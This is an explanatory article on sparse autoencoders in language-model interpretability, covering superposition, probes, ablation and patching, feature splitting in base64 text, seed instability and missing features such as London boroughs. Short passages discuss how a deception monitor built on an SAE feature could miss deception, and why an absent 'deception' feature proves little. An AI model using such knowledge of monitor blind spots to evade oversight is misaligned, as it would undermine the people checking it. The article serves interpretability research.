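# Sparse autoencoder features: what a model represents and what drives its behaviour

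## Sparse autoencoders, and the difference between representing and using

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. Many features are active on text with a clear theme, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal terms, so people can read the list as an inventory of what the model represents. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

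SAEs dominated interpretability research from May 2024 to March 2025, according to *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), a set of annotations to a comic song about the field. Researchers have since turned to a wider range of methods, though SAEs remain a standard tool. They still disagree about what an SAE's list of features is evidence for. A feature labelled "deception" may fire whenever a text involves deception, even if the model's answers don't depend on it.

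### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token. Some activations are inside the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), where each number is the output of one neuron. Others are in the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers use as input.

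Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when concepts outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

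Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other, so the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of several others. If most concepts are absent most of the time, clashes are rare and the network can filter out the faint signals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a network that had to store five concepts of varying importance in two numbers. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

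That shows superposition can occur, but it is less certain that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes this as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. The case against neurons has also weakened because Arora, Wu and colleagues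 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of very many, a second network might recover those directions. An SAE tries to do so in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

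The offset b_d shifts the activation so that the SAE models departures from a baseline. The matrix W_e has one row per feature, and each row measures how far the shifted activation points in a particular direction. The numbers in b_e act as thresholds. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so most features end up silent on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

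Here d_i is a vector of length one giving the direction that feature i adds, and b is an offset, which equals b_d in Bricken and colleagues' design. So a feature consists of a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds. The reconstruction error is the part of x that the sum leaves out. The SAE's width is its number of features, and its L0 is the average number that fire on one token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

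Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared error rewards accuracy. The sum of feature strengths, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Counting the active features would be more direct, but the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives training nothing to follow. The decoder directions have a fixed length for a related reason: otherwise training could shrink every f_i, stretch every d_i to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Even so, the penalty drags strengths below their proper values, an effect known as shrinkage. Some later designs avoid it. Top-k SAEs, for instance, keep the k largest entries of f and set the others to zero.

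This loss does not take into account how a feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a learned feature could therefore, in theory, reflect structure in the training text and have no relevance to the network's function. They also argue, reasonably, that because training doesn't use a feature's effects on output, those effects can serve as an independent check, but someone has to measure them.

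Feature labels also come from the text that activates a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each feature from samples of text on which it fires. They then had a language model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would fire on other text. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths is the feature's interpretability score. Among the first five features of one layer, scores ranged from 0.57, for a feature described as the number 5 plus some names and nouns, to −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

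The describing model had no information about a feature's effect on output, which can differ from what activates the feature even when the trigger is very clear. For example, one of Cunningham and colleagues' features fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token. The label "apostrophe" describes the trigger well, but a reader would have to guess the effect.

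### Three claims about one feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "past tense". A researcher who cites it may be making any of three claims, and papers easily switch from one to another.

- Decodability: the activation contains the information, so that someone with access to it could work out the tense.
- Unit: the feature is one of the model's own working parts, a direction that later layers treat as a single thing.
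- Use: the model's output on ordinary inputs depends on the feature's activity.

A good SAE feature is decent evidence of decodability more or less by construction, since the encoder computes it from the activation. The claim about units is harder to support. Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, imagines a language model trained on a corpus without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because it would help compress the activations. But the syntax was absent from the model's training data, so the model could hardly have learned a dedicated direction for it.

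In Heimersheim's other, higher-stakes example, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games finds a "strategic deception" feature, but the model actually uses something broader, such as "power dynamics", and the deceptive moves in those games happened to cluster. A monitor built on the feature would miss deception that arises from the same source in other settings. As a test, Heimersheim proposes mixing five real SAE features with five invented ones and seeing whether anyone can pick out the real ones without the dataset.

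Some evidence suggests that similar features appear in different models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and found an Arabic-script feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic-script feature. However, both transformers learned from the same text, so the text could explain the match.

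However, the lists of features are unstable. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their features, and that the frequent and semantically clear ones are the most stable. The loss also doesn't determine a unique set of features. Potts points out that the sparsity penalty can be the same whether one feature carries a concept or several share it, and a wider SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Features can still be useful, but these findings are a reason to treat a list of them as one workable description among several.

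### What probes had already shown

The distinction between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses predates SAEs. Around 2020, researchers debated it at length in work on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to predict a chosen concept, such as a word's part of speech. A probe can predict part of speech accurately even if the model doesn't use that information, so high accuracy was weaker evidence that the model had learned grammar than it first appeared.

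Early doubts concerned the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising each word's tag. On activations from the language model ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. By that measure, the linear probe (26.0 points) reveals far more about ELMo than the probe with a hidden layer (4.5 points), although the two are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech.

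Some researchers disputed the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but gets only one tag in the control task, which makes the task largely one of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution at all, after its own method reached 74.48% on them even though other tests had shown that method to be the most selective. Both objections concern what can be decoded from a model, and even a perfect control task would not show whether the model uses that information.

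In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one such encoder with 82.79% accuracy, against 82.93% for an encoder trained on equally many ordinary examples and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made vectors that the encoders started with. On the full dataset, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the same architecture's probing accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%. An activation can therefore contain information because it came in with the input and nothing removed it.

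In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deliberately removed the information a probe detects. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then passed the cleaned activations to the word-prediction step of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

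| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the starts of phrases about as well as parts of speech. Removing the part-of-speech information severely impaired the model's word prediction, but removing the phrase-start information did not. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with a property's importance to word prediction (p = 0.871).

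The result for syntactic dependencies is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The phrase result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Even for the last layer, it is fairer to say that BERT hardly used them than that it didn't use them. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for random directions.

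An SAE doesn't require anyone to pick the concept beforehand, as a probe does, so it is better for exploring. Neither method alone shows whether the model uses a concept it represents, and Potts classes both as correlational until someone uses them to intervene on the model.

### A toy example

A few lines of arithmetic show how far a feature list and the model's behaviour can come apart. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length one. Say that d₁ stands for "this text is in French" and d₂ for "this sentence is a question", and that the activation is

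x = 3d₁ + 1d₂.

Later layers compute the model's score for a question mark as y = 2d₂ · x. The French part of x contributes nothing to this score, and y = 2.

A good SAE recovers both features, with f₁ = 3 for French and f₂ = 1 for the question. Ranking features by how strongly they fire puts French first. However, ablating the French feature, which means setting f₁ to zero and subtracting 3d₁ from the activation, leaves the output at 2. Ablating the question feature reduces the output to 0.

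The training loss can also favour a feature that the output doesn't depend on over one that it does. For this activation, leaving out d₁ (French) adds 9 to the squared error, while leaving out d₂ (the question feature) adds only 1. An SAE with room for a single feature would therefore keep French and lose the question feature, which is the only one the output depends on. The sparsity penalty has a similar effect. With the directions fixed, the strengths that minimise the loss are 3 − λ/2 for French and 1 − λ/2 for the question feature, so at λ = 2 they are 2 and 0.

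An SAE's features also depend on its training text. If French and questions only ever occurred together there, always in this ratio, the SAE would do better with one merged feature pointing along 3d₁ + d₂. That feature fires at √10, about 3.16, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two features firing at 3 and 1. Ablating it takes the output to zero, so the claim that the model uses it holds, but the claim that it is one of the model's units fails, because later layers read only the d₂ part. The label "French question" would mislead on English questions, which were absent from the SAE's training text.

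Redundancy produces the opposite error. If a third perpendicular direction d₃ carries a copy of the question information, then x = 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. If the output depends on whichever copy is larger, then y = 2 max(f₂, f₃), which is again 2. Ablating either f₂ or f₃ alone leaves y at 2, because the other copy remains. Ablating both takes it to 0. A researcher who ablated one feature at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, though the output depends entirely on whether the sentence is a question. This is a practical worry because, as Barez and colleagues observe, many model behaviours run through several redundant pathways.

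### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

Experiments that test whether a model uses a feature mostly rely on four procedures. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" help to distinguish them. A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour.

**Ablation** tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on an ordinary input, replaces x with x − f_i d_i, and lets the remaining layers finish. This subtraction leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from removing the feature and not from the SAE's inaccuracy. Bricken and colleagues did this with their Arabic-script feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Ablating the feature hurt the model's predictions of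 Arabic characters, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts share. This is also evidence that the feature is specific, because the effect matches its label and little else changes.

Some researchers set the feature to its average over many inputs instead of zero. Potts prefers the average because both operations replace the feature's value rather than remove it, and an average is at least a coherent default. A feature that is almost always on may never be zero in normal operation, so the model's response to a zero is weak evidence about how the feature affects it at normal values.

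**Patching** swaps in a value from a different input. Potts gives an example with sums. A model answers 2 × (3 + 5) with 16 and 3 × (2 + 1) with 9. If some internal vector stores the result of the bracket, copying that vector from the second run into the first should make the model answer 6. For SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues write the patched activation as

x′ = x + Σ (c̄_j − c_j) d_j

where c_j is a feature's strength in the original run, c̄_j its strength in the other run, and the sum covers only the features under test. They used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is the other person in the story, and swapped that person's name. Patching SAE features moved the model's predictions to the new name with fewer edits than patching principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the activations.

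Patching can test whether a feature is sufficient, at least given everything else in the receiving run. In the toy model with two copies, f₂ and f₃ are both zero when the input is a statement, and so is the output. Patching in f₂ = 1 raises the output to 2, so each copy is sufficient but not necessary. If the output instead depended on the smaller of the two, ablating either would reduce it to zero and patching in only one would have no effect, so each would be necessary but not sufficient. A study that uses only ablation or only patching can therefore miss a feature that the other test would catch.

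**Steering** means setting a feature to a chosen value, often a high one, and observing what the model produces. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from one to ten, fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and sampled continuations to check that the effect agreed with the label. Steering shows what a direction can do, but it is poor evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength, particularly when the chosen value lies outside the normal range. If the toy output also contained the term max(0, f₁ − 10), setting the French feature to 50 would add 40 to the question-mark score, although the feature adds nothing at its ordinary value of 3.

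**Attribution** is a shortcut. Ablating every feature takes one run of the model per feature, which is slow when there are tens of thousands. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation comes from a single backward pass, and from it one can estimate the effect of every ablation at once:

attribution of feature i = (gradient · d_i) × f_i

In the first toy model, the gradient is 2d₂. The attribution is 2d₂ · d₁ × 3 = 0 for the French feature and 2 × 1 = 2 for the question feature. Both match the ablation results because the output is linear. The estimate is wrong in the model with two copies. The gradient is undefined when the copies are tied, so let the weaker one be 0.9 instead of 1. The stronger copy then has an attribution of 2, but ablating it lowers the output only from 2 to 1.8. The weaker copy has an attribution of zero, even though it alone keeps the output at 1.8 when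 the stronger copy is ablated. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of gradient methods, whose first-order estimates can miss nonlinear effects and interactions. Attribution is useful for shortlisting features, but those features still need to be ablated, both individually and in groups.

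## Base64 text in a small transformer: how one feature splits into several

Wider SAEs tend to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The number of features a concept gets therefore depends partly on the width chosen for the SAE. Splitting also complicates causal tests, because several features in a wide SAE may share an effect that a single feature had in a narrow one.

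In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described feature splitting in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing data with only 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". Base64 text looks random to a human reader.

The SAE with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which together covered the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 features had many more.

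### What the three features track

Two of the three features were easy to identify, since one fires mostly on letters within base64 and the other mostly on digits. They raise the model's scores for largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature raises the scores for digits much less. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It always merges neighbouring digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a token made of a single digit, the model can therefore predict that the next character is not a digit, even if the string is otherwise random.

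The third feature followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Each base64 character stands for six bits, so four characters encode three bytes. In the standard numbering I is 8, C is 2, A is 0 and g is 32, which makes "ICAg" in binary

001000 000010 000000 100000.

Regrouping the bits into eights gives 00100000 three times. That is 32, the code for a space in ASCII, the standard encoding of plain English text. The whole token encodes six spaces in a row, which suggested that the feature fires on base64 strings that encode readable text.

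To check, the researchers decoded the strings on which each feature fired most strongly. A string decodes properly only from the right starting point in a group of four characters, so they chose the stretch that gave the most printable characters. This makes any string look slightly more like text, so the features need to be compared with one another. The third feature's top examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, while the other two features' top examples did not. Probably no one would train a probe for this distinction without having seen the feature first.

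The splits also affect what the features predict. In the narrowest SAE, one feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. The SAE with 16,384 features has a version for machine learning text that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Features from a narrow SAE sometimes merge as well as split in a wider one, so they don't form a strict tree.

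### Features that fire together but have different output weights

Bricken and colleagues used their second transformer to compare features by their activity, meaning whether two features fire on the same tokens, and by their output weights. A feature's output weights are how much a unit of its activity adds to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. These weights are easy to compute in a one-layer model, where features affect the scores almost linearly.

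The two models' features were fairly similar in activity. The median feature in the first model's 4,096-feature SAE had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Output weights agreed much less. The two Arabic-script features had an activity correlation of 0.91 but an output-weight correlation of only 0.23. The most extreme pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activity correlated at 0.98, but their output weights correlated negatively.

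Both features strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows "pone", so they don't have opposite effects, even though they affect almost every other token in the vocabulary differently. Bricken and colleagues attribute these differences to interference. Because of superposition, raising one token's score also slightly changes the scores of thousands of others. These side effects do little harm if the rest of the model has already made those tokens implausible, so training does little to correct them, and two models end up with different ones.

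They therefore tried a measure closer to how the model uses the features. For each position in a sample of text, they calculated a feature's attribution by multiplying its activity by its output weight for the token that came next. Features that fired together across the two models also helped to predict the same tokens, so attribution agreed well with activity. Some of this agreement is expected, because attribution is calculated from activity. But the measure ignores weights on tokens that never follow, so it avoids the problem with the "pone" pair.

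Later work supports the interference explanation. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network twice to represent 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. The weights that lowered the loss were similar in both runs and the rest were unrelated, much like the 2023 plots. Olah and colleagues also point out that the base64 feature's useful weights overlap in size with its interference weights, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

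*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a real one-layer transformer. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight affects the model's predictions about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from "IN" do, because other parts of the model outweigh it. When the researchers expanded the model into all its token-to-token and feature-to-token weights and removed the 70% with the least effect, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats. A list of the tokens that a feature most promotes is therefore an unreliable guide to what the feature does on real text.

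### Fine-grained features or composites

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited width would find. In their account, the model represents closely related features in nearly the same direction, and a narrow SAE has too few features to represent each one separately, so it covers each cluster with one. On this fine-grained view, the narrow SAE is a usable summary, and widening it brings its features closer to the ideal set.

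The rival view is that the fine features are composites, which SAEs learn because they reduce the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every object with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. Both sets allow perfect reconstruction, but a single "blue square" feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate "blue" and "square" features, as the merged "French question" feature did. An SAE with room for nine features therefore does better with the composites, even if colour and shape are independent.

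The two views have different consequences for monitoring a model. If later layers use "blue", a wide SAE may have no single feature that tracks it.

Base64 could fit either view. The digit feature might combine "base64" with "single digit", since the tokeniser presumably merges digits in ordinary text too. The ASCII feature is harder to explain as a composite, because only encoded data can be decoded to readable text.

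Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that cannot be divided further. They first moved features between SAEs of different widths, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small or of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features in the wider SAE with no similar feature in the narrower one tended to improve the narrower SAE's reconstruction when added to it, so the narrower SAE had missed some information entirely rather than just describing it coarsely. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" appeared at a width of 1,536 and had no counterpart at 768. Adding features that did have similar ones in the narrower SAE tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. These features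 had to replace the old ones instead. Some resembled several features of the narrower SAE at once, as composites would.

To look for parts within features, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke an Albert Einstein feature into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

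This is good evidence that directions in wide SAEs share components, but weaker evidence that the model uses those components. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The fine-grained view also predicts shared components, because Bricken and colleagues expected related features to point in similar directions when they have similar effects on the output. The meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, so the components it finds may depend on the width chosen for it.

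### Which features come back with a new seed

Training an SAE again on the same activations recovers only some of its features, though it should recover them all if they were the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the match held for both encoder and decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them on the small model Pythia 160M, and two with 131,072 features each shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the others.

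Many of the unmatched features are hard to dismiss as noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for distinguishing text that activated it from text that didn't. Its paired feature in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10. So a clear label doesn't show that another SAE would learn the same feature.

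SAEs trained with the older sum-of-strengths penalty, as Bricken and colleagues' were, learn much more consistent features across seeds than top-k SAEs do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With the older penalty, 76% to 81% were stable and under 1% were unstable, though those SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

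The unstable features affect the model's predictions less than their number suggests. Because unstable features fire less often than stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, and the model's next-token loss still rose far less than when they removed stable features. Unstable features tend to track surface details such as substrings and punctuation. As a group, they occupy much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, so each SAE seems to divide that region differently. In a synthetic test with known features, SAEs reliably recovered features that had their own dimensions, but recovered those that had to share a two-dimensional plane only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models.

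### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg made the most developed case so far that there is a true list of features after all, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few "atoms" (at most K) from a fixed, very long list. From this they prove that a narrow SAE that allows the right number of active features recovers the atoms most common in its training text, rather than categories of its own, and that a wider one recovers more.

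More precisely, let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the summed shares of all atoms beyond the m most common. Under some conditions on the data, an SAE of width m with close to the lowest achievable error recovers every atom for which

p ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Widening the SAE shrinks T(m), so rarer atoms pass the threshold. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until they need to describe a tree standing alone, and then they need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. With enough variety in what one has to describe, "tree" and "sidewalk" are the better vocabulary.

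The theory predicts that common features should persist as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE, again at a cosine similarity of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually near zero, so similarity between the collections doesn't easily explain the overlap between SAEs.

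A second prediction is that, as an SAE gets more features, a general feature can split into specific ones and later return. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one feature for these atoms, an SAE learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single feature fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, including "pet". Peng and colleagues found this pattern for inputs starting with the letter "a". The table gives the share of inputs on which the general "a" feature fired.

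| SAE width | Active features allowed | Inputs in "ab" | Inputs in "ap" | Inputs in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those inputs in place of the general "a" feature, and each had some of the general "a" direction mixed in. This is a case of absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a specific one fires. But the widest SAE also had a looser limit on active features, and when the researchers gave the narrower SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared. Much of the splitting therefore came from forcing the SAE to use too few features at a time. This favours the composite view, though the composites may be avoidable.

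It also suggests another way to read the GPT-2 experiments. Leask and colleagues' SAEs grew 128-fold in width, from 768 to 98,304 features, but the average number active on a token rose only from 35 to 44. If GPT-2's activations contain more atoms than that at a time, Peng and colleagues would expect composites. Nobody knows the right number for GPT-2, however, and allowing more active features makes top-k SAEs agree less across seeds, as Paulo and Belrose found. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with the share of unstable features rising from 5% with 32 active features to 12% with 80.

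The findings on stability are easier to reconcile. Finding a narrow SAE's features in a much wider one is a less demanding test than matching the features of two wide SAEs one to one. All three groups also found that frequent features are generally more reproducible, although Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of frequent features that had no match. If SAEs mostly share their frequent features and differ more in their rare ones, that would produce both the 70% and the 30%.

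The core may still not consist of the model's own units. The theory defines atoms by how well they describe activations, so a regularity in the text that the model merely passes along could count as an atom. Studying embedding models can't settle this, because the vector under study is the model's output and no later layers use it. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next place to test the theory.

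### Splitting and ablation

Splitting can make a causal feature look unimportant. Suppose the correct next token in a base64 string scores 3 points higher than the next most likely token. In the narrow SAE, the single base64 feature contributes 4 points to that lead, so ablating it changes the model's answer. In the wider SAE, the letter feature and the ASCII feature contribute 2 points each. Ablating either one leaves a lead of 1 point, so the answer stays the same, but ablating both changes it. A researcher who ablated features one at a time and recorded only whether the answer changed would conclude from the narrow SAE that the model uses base64 information, and from the wider SAE that it doesn't.

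Averaging can also hide an effect. The digit feature can affect the model's output only where it fires, so if one base64 token in six is a digit, the feature's average effect over all base64 text is a sixth of its average effect on digits.

*Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of the features behind chatbot personas, reports a preliminary check in which ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The study explains that other features carry the same information at the same token, and that the model can recover it from other tokens. It uses steering instead, which adds a signal and so doesn't depend on removing every copy. This avoids false negatives, but steering is still poor evidence about the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

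Ablating features in groups tests more directly whether they drive the model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features together cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smaller for five features from another type of SAE on a different task, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the other sets.

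Features ablated as a group have to do the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features for particular names in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must work out who receives something. Ablating one feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 points on average when the feature's own name was the answer, and barely changed it otherwise. Ablating fifteen at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which the study attributes to redundant pathways. That may be right, but features for fifteen different names are mostly irrelevant to any one prompt, so the test is weak evidence about whether several features do the same job for a single name. One way to find candidates for a group is to look for features with similar decoder directions. This would miss cases like Peng and colleagues' widest SAE, where the features for different "a" prefixes were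 almost perpendicular, so it is worth also checking which features fire together.

Results also depend on which family of SAEs one uses. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that fire on just one vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, and families still differed when applied to the same model.

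Some of the disagreement between SAEs may arise because researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token varies from one SAE to another. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. A feature and its counterpart in another SAE peaked on the same token only 13.9% of the time. Differences between the SAEs in which features mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, and fell to roughly zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens. Splitting makes it harder to measure at the same tokens, because a wide SAE's letter and digit features peak on different tokens, and the narrow SAE's single base64 feature could peak on either.

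## London boroughs and harmful requests: concepts missing from the feature list

Splitting gives some concepts several features, but others have none, even when the model clearly represents them. Feature completeness is the share of the concepts a model represents that have a feature in the list. It matters most to someone who wants to rule something out, for instance by searching the list for signs of deception and finding none.

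### Testing for missing concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested completeness on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest SAE, about 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live features.

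To check whether an SAE had a feature for a given concept, the researchers went through three steps:

1. They gave the model a prompt containing the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five features that fired most strongly and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each one responds to.
3. A person read the five descriptions and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing.

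The standard was fairly strict. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't qualify, but one of such physicists and "especially" Feynman barely qualified.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 without one. The model must have represented those 13 somehow to name them, so a concept missing from the feature list may still be represented in the model.

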